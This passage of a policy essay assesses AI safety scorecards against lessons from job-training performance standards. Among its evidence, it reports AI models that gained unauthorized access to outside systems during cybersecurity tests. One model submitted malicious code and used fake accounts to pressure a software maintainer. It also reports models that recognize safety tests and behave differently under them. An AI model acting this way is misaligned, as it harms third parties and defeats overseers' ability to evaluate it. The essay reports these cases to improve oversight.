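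Some of the companies gave competition as the reason. If one careful company stops while others continue, it may lose its lead to less careful ones without making anyone safer. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But as the institute describes these proposals, well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would all have to stop at the same time and on the same verifiable terms. No company offered to pause first, and the proposals didn't specify what would trigger or end a pause.

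The companies' argument has some merit. A promise to pause even if competitors don't is worth little if competitive pressure would make the company break it, and a conditional promise may at least be honest. But if each company will pause only when the others do, they can all keep their promises without anyone pausing. The original pledges were meant to work even when competitors kept going, and the new conditions remove that protection.

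Weakening a pledge is not in itself evidence of gaming. Anthropic first promised to pause in 2023, a year before the first AI Safety Index, so it can't have made the promise to earn a grade there. Companies may have believed in their pledges and changed their minds as competition grew. But the record does show that companies can get credit on a scorecard for commitments that don't last, just as training centers got credit for jobs that didn't last.

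Losing that credit may also have little effect on a company's overall score. Anthropic's safety framework got the best grade, a B−, despite the criticism, because reviewers judged it the most detailed. A drop from a B to a B− for the weaker pledge would have lowered the company's overall score by only 0.05.

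## Do better grades mean safer companies?

Researchers could compare training centers' scores with the effects of training because a lottery had kept some applicants out. Nobody has a similar check for AI safety grades. It would require comparing the harm a company causes with the harm it would cause without its safety practices. Outsiders see only part of the actual harm, and they don't see what would have happened without those practices.

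### Why there is no equivalent experiment

Nobody can randomly assign AI companies to good or bad safety practices, and there are too few companies to learn much from comparing them. The AI Safety Index grades nine companies, while the National JTPA Study covered about 20,000 people. With nine companies, the rank correlation between grades and harm would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

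The worst harms are also rare or have not happened yet. Suppose a careful company has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic accident each year and a careless one has a 3 percent chance. After ten years, there is a two-thirds chance that neither has had an accident, in which case their records would look the same.

Researchers can count the more common harms, but the count depends on how many people use a company's products. A chatbot with a hundred times as many users will probably lead to more lawsuits, even if each user is safer. Researchers can test a single safeguard by running the same model with and without it, but a company's grade also depends on its management, its research and what it publishes.

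### Safety scores that rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides how capable a model is, using 26 chat models. Each model's capability score was a weighted combination of its scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, with the weights chosen to make the models differ most. This combination captured 71 percent of the variation in the test scores.

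They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
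|---|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that a judge prefers | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −67% |
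| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

The average correlation between ability tests was 67.5 percent, so TruthfulQA followed general ability more closely than one ability test typically followed another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A company could train a larger model, score higher on those benchmarks and advertise the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

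The way a benchmark calculates its score can be enough to cause the problem. One safety property is calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always expresses the same confidence, the score is

(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first term measures calibration. Suppose one model assigns 60 percent confidence to each answer and is right 60 percent of the time, while another assigns 100 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time. The first model is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score of 0.24 is worse than the overconfident model's 0.10. In Ren and colleagues' data, Brier scores had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure that leaves out the second term.

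A safety score can combine safety work with general ability, just as a job-training center's employment rate combined what the center added with what its clients brought. Ren and colleagues also give an example of a company making this mistake. The bias benchmark BBQ includes easier questions in which the context settles the answer, and its makers present them as a contrast to the ambiguous ones. Google DeepMind reported scores on the easier questions as a measure of safety, although they had a 77 percent correlation with capability.

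However, a score that rises with capability can still be useful. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off, whether or not a safety team deserves the credit. A customer choosing a model cares about that result, but anyone who wants to reward safety work needs to know how much the work contributed to it. More capable models also have more of the knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so a rising truthfulness score doesn't mean that total risk is falling.

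The figures come from models that companies have long since replaced, and those models ranged from very small to large. Today's leading models differ less in ability, so capability may explain less of the difference in their safety scores. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

It is unclear how much this affects the AI Safety Index. Its Current Harms domain uses four sets of benchmarks, including one from the Center for AI Safety, where most of Ren's coauthors worked, but reviewers also consider other evidence. Still, the four companies with the best overall grades are the four that the Future of Life Institute describes as racing hardest toward the frontier of capability. This may be because companies with dangerous models take more care, or because rich companies can afford more testing and more people to document it.

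A company's grade may also depend on where it is based. Chinese companies make fewer voluntary safety commitments, and the institute says this may partly reflect how China regulates AI. To make the comparison fairer, the institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese rules, but each reviewer decides how much allowance to make.

### When scorecards agree

If scorecards that use different evidence rank companies in the same order, the ranking is more believable. The best current comparison is between the Index and FAR.AI's tests of how much it costs to get past a model's safeguards. FAR.AI published its results in late July 2026, after the Index came out, so the Index's reviewers couldn't have used them.

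| Company | Index, overall | Index, Current Harms | FAR.AI's estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | Over $14,000 (none found) |
| OpenAI | C | C | Over $14,000 (none found) |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Under $300 |
| xAI | F | F | $58 |

The overall order matches, but a random ordering of the four companies would fit FAR.AI's results equally well one time in twelve. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the same grade for Current Harms, although attacking OpenAI's model would cost more than 45 times as much as attacking Google DeepMind's. Both results can be right, because the grade also covers privacy, military use and past incidents, but a customer worried about misuse would learn more from FAR.AI's results.

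FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes its ranking as "a floor, not a clean bill of health", partly because FAR.AI tested a selection of attacks and held some back.

Other rankings differ. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, published by a security company, ranked xAI's Grok 4.7 third, behind two of Anthropic's models. FAR.AI had tested Grok 4.5. xAI may have improved its safeguards between versions, or the two sets of tests may measure different things. Gray Swan's test of cheating by AI agents put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, the reverse of their order in the Index.

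Safety results can also go out of date quickly. In December 2025 the UK government reported, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that its testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, up from minutes for the previous generation of models. Every system tested still had some weakness, and protection varied between companies.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) report that recent models also often recognize safety tests. The models may therefore behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

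Agreement between scorecards is weaker evidence that their grades are accurate when they share evidence, as the Index and SaferAI's ratings do. Even raters who gather evidence separately may rely on the same company documents. If a company describes a practice it doesn't follow, every rater who believes the description will make the same mistake.

The Index's scores are also fairly consistent with those in its previous edition. For the eight companies in both editions, the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 and July 2026 scores have a rank correlation of about 0.79. The top three kept their order, and none of their scores changed by more than 0.07. This consistency doesn't show that the scores are accurate. The two editions used nearly the same indicators and reviewers, so any error in the method would probably appear in both.

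The order changed more in the middle of the table, where only 0.19 points had separated five companies in December. xAI's score then fell by 0.52 and Meta's rose by 0.22. Reviewers had substantive criticisms of xAI, including reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors, but the company had also stopped answering the survey. The overall score doesn't show how much each contributed to xAI's drop.

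### Grades compared with conduct

A more direct check is to compare what companies promise with what they do. In 2023 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024.

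The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to copy a model. They averaged 17 percent there, and 11 companies got zero.

These scores measure conduct only as far as companies publish evidence of it. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis, partly for fairness, because companies then "control their scores by deciding what information to publish". A company can therefore score zero even if it acted, because it published nothing about what it did. Secrecy about how model weights are protected is easy to defend, since a detailed account could help a thief. Some of the 16 companies also mostly don't develop models, so they had less to protect.

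The six companies with the highest scores were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They may have kept more of their promises, or they may just have published more. Wang and colleagues modeled their method on the Transparency Index, and the two projects share researchers, so similar results would be weak evidence about the companies' conduct.

The evidence on whistleblowing is closer to a measure of conduct, because the AI Safety Index covers how companies treat employees who speak up as well as what their policies say. Reviewers found that the record didn't match the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the company had enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticizing it. This is the best evidence in the Index that a company can have a good policy and still behave badly, though some of the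 evidence against the companies consists of allegations.

Reviewers also saw companies with strong benchmark results face claims of serious harm. OpenAI, for example, did well on benchmarks, but a family has sued it over a teenager's suicide. Reviewers lowered some Current Harms grades because of such claims. A comparison of these grades with lawsuits would therefore show agreement partly because reviewers had already counted the lawsuits. A fair test would use only harms that came to light after the grading.

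Two sets of incidents at Anthropic, the company with the best grade, meet that condition, and they show why even a fair test would be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses that the company's models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems four times during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

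Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found another problem in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its Mythos 5 model went beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) called the incident serious but said it had caused no real-world harm. The testers had given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic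 puts on its generally released models were off.

These incidents are a reason not to treat the best grade as a guarantee of safe models, but they don't show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors. If researchers ranked companies by disclosed incidents, a company that searched millions of transcripts could look worse than one that never searched.

### The case for scorecards anyway

Scorecards can do some good even if nobody can show that better grades lead to fewer accidents. Five companies gave the institute what Cumming called "critical new information" in response to its December 2025 survey. Employees can use a published whistleblowing policy when deciding whether to report a danger, and researchers can check a published test for errors.

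Clear commitments are useful even when companies break them. Four companies weakened their promises to pause, and outsiders could tell because the earlier versions were in writing. Outsiders can't catch a company retreating from a safety framework it never published. It therefore makes sense to grade commitments to get companies to state their rules, but credit for a promise isn't evidence that the company will keep it.

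Expert reviewers also have an advantage over a simple employment rate, which counted brief and lasting jobs alike. They can mark down a policy they think is empty, as the Index's reviewers did with Meta's whistleblowing rules. The reviewers also gave xAI a D for its safety framework, calling its danger thresholds "effectively non-binding" because nobody at the company clearly had the authority to act on them.

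That judgment depends on what the reviewers know. They could discount Meta's policy because they had evidence of how the company treated critics, but a company whose failures stay private would still get credit for its policy. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how closely the seven experts agree or whether they treat policies that exist only on paper the same way at every company.

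## Which job-training remedies could work for AI scorecards?

Heckman and colleagues wanted their findings to help people design other incentive systems in government. Applying the job-training record to AI companies, which aren't public agencies, is reasoning by analogy. The record shows which rules centers found ways around, but not whether AI companies would respond in the same way.

### How the two settings differ

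JTPA had more than 600 training centers, enough for the Department of Labor to estimate how much a poor local economy or a high share of welfare recipients lowered a center's results. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, too few for that kind of estimate.

The department also paid for the programs. It could order centers to count a client and could take money away from those that didn't perform. The Future of Life Institute can only publish a bad grade, which a company can ignore. Private raters do have the advantage of speed. Congress took until 1992 to repeal a cost measure that the department had stopped using in 1990, while the institute can rewrite an indicator for its next edition, about six months later.

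Job-training centers served similar kinds of people from year to year and kept dated records on each person. But an AI company may replace its best model within months, and last year's test results then apply to a product that few people still use.

The hardest difference to overcome is that job-training programs could count jobs people really had, even if the employment rate was a crude measure. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that humans lose control of AI systems, and that companies rarely make standardized claims about it that an outsider could check. Remedies that make records more complete should therefore carry over better than remedies that depend on a good measure of results.

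The rewards for looking safe may also be growing. Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public at an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion. *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company gave a lot of space to its safety measures in its October investor presentation. If investors start to care about safety grades, companies will have more reason to game them than most training centers had.

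### Which models count

From 1992, centers had to count everyone they had assessed and helped, not just those who found work. A scorecard could similarly cover every model above a stated capability level, including models that only the company's staff use, instead of letting the company choose one.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes close to this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed each participating company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, regardless of model releases. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But they had volunteered, and they decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

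For released models, raters could adopt a fixed rule tomorrow. For internal ones they need someone who can find out how many there are.

### Counting silence

Suppose a company would earn a B (3.0) on five of the six Risk Assessment indicators and a D (1.0) on the sixth if it answered honestly. With equal weights, its average is 2.67. If it stays silent on the sixth and reviewers leave that indicator out of the average, its average rises to 3.0. If reviewers count silence as an F (0), the average falls to 2.5, so the company does better by answering.

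This rule is easy to adopt, but it does little to companies that already have an F overall, as three of the four that didn't answer the 2026 survey do. It also rewards a false answer as much as a true one. Raters could ask for proof of a random sample of answers, but the penalties would have to be large. For a lie that adds one point to lower a company's score on average, the penalty for getting caught must exceed nine points if raters check one answer in ten, or three points if they check one in four.

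If a company has a security reason not to answer in public, raters could accept confirmation from an outsider who has seen the evidence.

### Outsiders inside the companies

WIA measured follow-up results with wage records that employers had filed for another purpose, so the centers no longer controlled those results. AI safety has no equivalent records. The closest thing is a new arrangement in which outside evaluators work inside a company.

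On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. On November 16, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table gives the terms of three of these arrangements.

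| Arrangement | Access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk team has | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions in narrow, preset categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
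| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI may request redactions, and nothing about internal-only models can appear |

Anthropic doesn't pay METR, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples of what Anthropic can have redacted. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

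In the first large assessment after the announcement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it had announced. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers mostly have to take those conclusions on trust.

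OpenAI's assessors have less freedom. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, and OpenAI's board-level safety committee will get an unredacted copy of the findings. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

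In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

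In the other two assignments, METR will look for misbehavior, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likens Goodfire's assignment to contract work. A scorecard should give METR's assignment more weight than Goodfire's as outside evidence.

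Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges is right about the authority, since an AI company can end a voluntary arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

METR's record so far is better than that criticism suggests. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote a later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. They report no redactions and no changed conclusions. That is reassuring about this review but less so about vetoes in general, because the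 public wouldn't see a review that a company had blocked.

Using evidence gathered by outsiders is the most valuable of these remedies, and scorecards could start now. Raters should give labs credit based on the terms under which outside assessors get access and publish their findings, not merely for having them.

### What the law makes companies report

Governments can demand what raters can only request. The table gives the main terms of three sets of rules as lawmakers adopted them.

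| Rules | Timing | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Took effect in January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

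The EU Code is voluntary. It gives companies one way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

SB 53 addresses some of the ways developers could game scorecards. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarize their risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

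The fines vary greatly in severity. A $1 million penalty under the state laws is one two-millionth of Anthropic's expected valuation, so the publicity of a case would probably matter more than the money. A fine of three percent of worldwide revenue would be a serious cost to any company.

These reports could serve AI safety scorecards as wage records serve job-training standards, but raters can't see most of them. Companies send their incident reports to officials. California's yearly public summaries, which begin in 2027, are to be anonymized, so nobody could use them to grade a particular company. Regulators could help by publishing a few comparable facts about each company, such as whether it reported on time.

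### A cut-off date nobody knows

A company that knows the cut-off date can hold back bad news until the date has passed. Raters could instead choose the date at random and announce it only afterward. Suppose editions are 26 weeks apart and a company is willing to delay a bad result by four weeks. With a random cut-off, that delay has about a 15 percent chance of keeping the result out of the next edition.

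Job-training officials moved the dates for measuring results later and gave centers less control over them, but centers still knew the dates in advance. There is therefore less evidence for unannounced dates than for the other remedies. They are easy to try, however, and raters could still let companies correct factual errors afterward. They won't help with results that a company never publishes.

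Continuous updating would go further, but seven expert reviewers can't regrade nine companies every week. Raters could instead save copies of the companies' policies on random days and have the reviewers grade all the copies twice a year.

### Credit for promises

OpenAI's embedded assessors show the trouble with grading promises. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators employee-like access. A scorecard published that month might have given OpenAI the same credit as Anthropic. By November the terms were much narrower. Mowshowitz thinks they don't meet Altman's pledge but plausibly satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Raters would have to decide which of the two promises to grade.

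Giving companies credit only for promises they have kept works when the promises come due quickly. But nobody can tell whether a company will keep a promise to pause in an emergency until one happens. If such promises got no credit before then, companies would have less reason to put them in writing.

Raters could give some credit at first and take away more if the company later weakens the promise. Let c be the credit for making it, d the net loss if the company backs out, and q the chance that it keeps its word. On average the promise raises its score only if

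qc − (1 − q)d > 0, or q > d / (c + d)

If the deduction for a broken promise (d) equals the credit for a kept one (c), a company that cares only about its score will make a promise when it thinks it is more than 50 percent likely to keep it. If d is three times c, the company has to be at least 75 percent sure. Too large a deduction would discourage honest companies from making promises they aren't certain they can keep.

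SB 53 legally penalizes companies that break their published frameworks. A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. That makes weakened commitments visible, but it may encourage companies to promise less in the first place.

### Allowing for a harder job

JTPA's adjustment formula for the adult employment rate used at least eight local factors. A regression with eight factors and an intercept has nine coefficients, which is generally enough to fit nine companies exactly. Every company would then score on target, whatever it did about safety. Using only two or three factors would avoid this, but one unusual company could still change everyone's target.

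Raters have more data on individual models than on companies, so they could adjust a benchmark score for a model's general ability. But models from the same company resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models would.

A better reason not to copy this remedy is that lower safety targets for companies with more dangerous models would make it easier to get a good grade while building such models. In job training, lower targets for centers with harder-to-serve clients encouraged them to serve people whom Congress wanted served. With dangerous models, the public needs stronger safeguards, however hard they are to provide. Raters should set requirements that rise with a model's capabilities, and leave statistical adjustment to researchers who want to know how much safety work contributed to a score.

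### Credit for bad news

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a small but telling difference between the public and private versions of a report. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

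A threshold makes a tiny difference look important, as it does for a job-training center that finishes just above its standard. Nothing here shows that Anthropic adjusted its estimate to stay under a limit. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

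The public knows about this disagreement because Anthropic let METR see the private report. If a scorecard only lowered Anthropic's score for the disagreement, other companies would learn not to show outsiders their private reports. But a scorecard that gave credit for any unfavorable result would be easy to game, since a company could publish a few harmless failures.

The better target is a complete record, which was also the aim of the 1992 enrollment rule. AI companies could list each safety test with an outside body before running it, then publish the result or explain why they can't. If a company ran 20 tests, passed 12 and published only those, readers could see from the list that eight results were missing and ask about them. A company could still run a quiet trial before listing the test, so the list works best when someone inside the company can check when the tests were run.

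### New questions every edition

Indicators become less informative as companies learn to satisfy them, but changing them makes progress hard to track. The Transparency Index changed most of its questions in 2025, so that year's fall in scores is hard to interpret. The AI Safety Index changes less between editions, so its grades are easier to compare, but companies can prepare for most of the questions.

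Raters can limit the loss of comparability between editions by grading one edition with both the old and the new indicators. Suppose a company scores 60 on the old indicators and 48 on the new ones, then 52 on the new ones in the next edition. Without the double grading, it would appear to have fallen eight points, even though it gained four on the new indicators. Grading twice adds work for the reviewers, but only in editions where the indicators change much.

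Replacing a few indicators each time, on a schedule announced in advance, seems a reasonable compromise. Some new indicators may not be better than the old ones, since new measures had mixed effects in job training.

### One indicator, written twice

External testing before release is one of the Index's 37 indicators. The institute's version involves expert judgment and six survey questions. A much simpler version, easy to game, might read:

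> Did an outside organization test the company's flagship model for dangerous capabilities before its public release? Yes earns full marks.

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4 and would probably earn full marks for most releases, but a hurried test would earn the same marks. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported METR's complaint that it had less time to test o3 and o4-mini than it had for earlier models.

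The simple version leaves two openings that a redesign could close. One is late testing, in which staff use a model widely before any outsider sees it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during this internal use, long before release. The other is buried results, in which the company decides whether the tester can publish. A stricter version could read:

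> The score covers every model that the company released, or that more than 50 of its staff could use, since the last edition. It is the share of those models that meet two conditions: outside testing began before more than 50 staff could use the model, and the testers could publish their findings without the company's consent, apart from redactions in narrow categories named before testing began. A condition counts as unmet if the company gives no evidence for it.

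Here is how an invented company with four models would do:

| Model | Tested before wide staff use | Testers free to publish | Counts toward the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship, released | No, testing began two weeks before release | Yes | No |
| Smaller model, released | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coding model, internal | Yes | No | No |
| Research model, internal | No outside test | No | No |

The simple version gives this company full marks because outsiders tested its flagship before release. The stricter one gives it 25 percent.

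Current arrangements would often fail the stricter version. Transluce can't publish anything about OpenAI's internal-only models. The terms Anthropic announced for METR would satisfy the condition on publishing, but Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment would not. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an important fallback, the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Raters could give partial credit for this right.

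The new version can also be gamed. A company could let exactly 50 people use a model, or call a new model an update to an old one. It could also choose a friendly tester, or give a good one too little time. Preventing this would require minimum testing periods, rules on testers' independence, and someone with enough access to check the list of models. No wording solves the problem that models may behave differently when they recognize a test.

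We also don't know whether stricter indicators would change what companies do. Raters could test part of this by choosing at random which claims to verify from the 333 combinations of nine companies and 37 indicators. If they told companies their choices in advance, comparing those claims with the rest would show whether checking changes what companies report, but not whether it makes their models safer.
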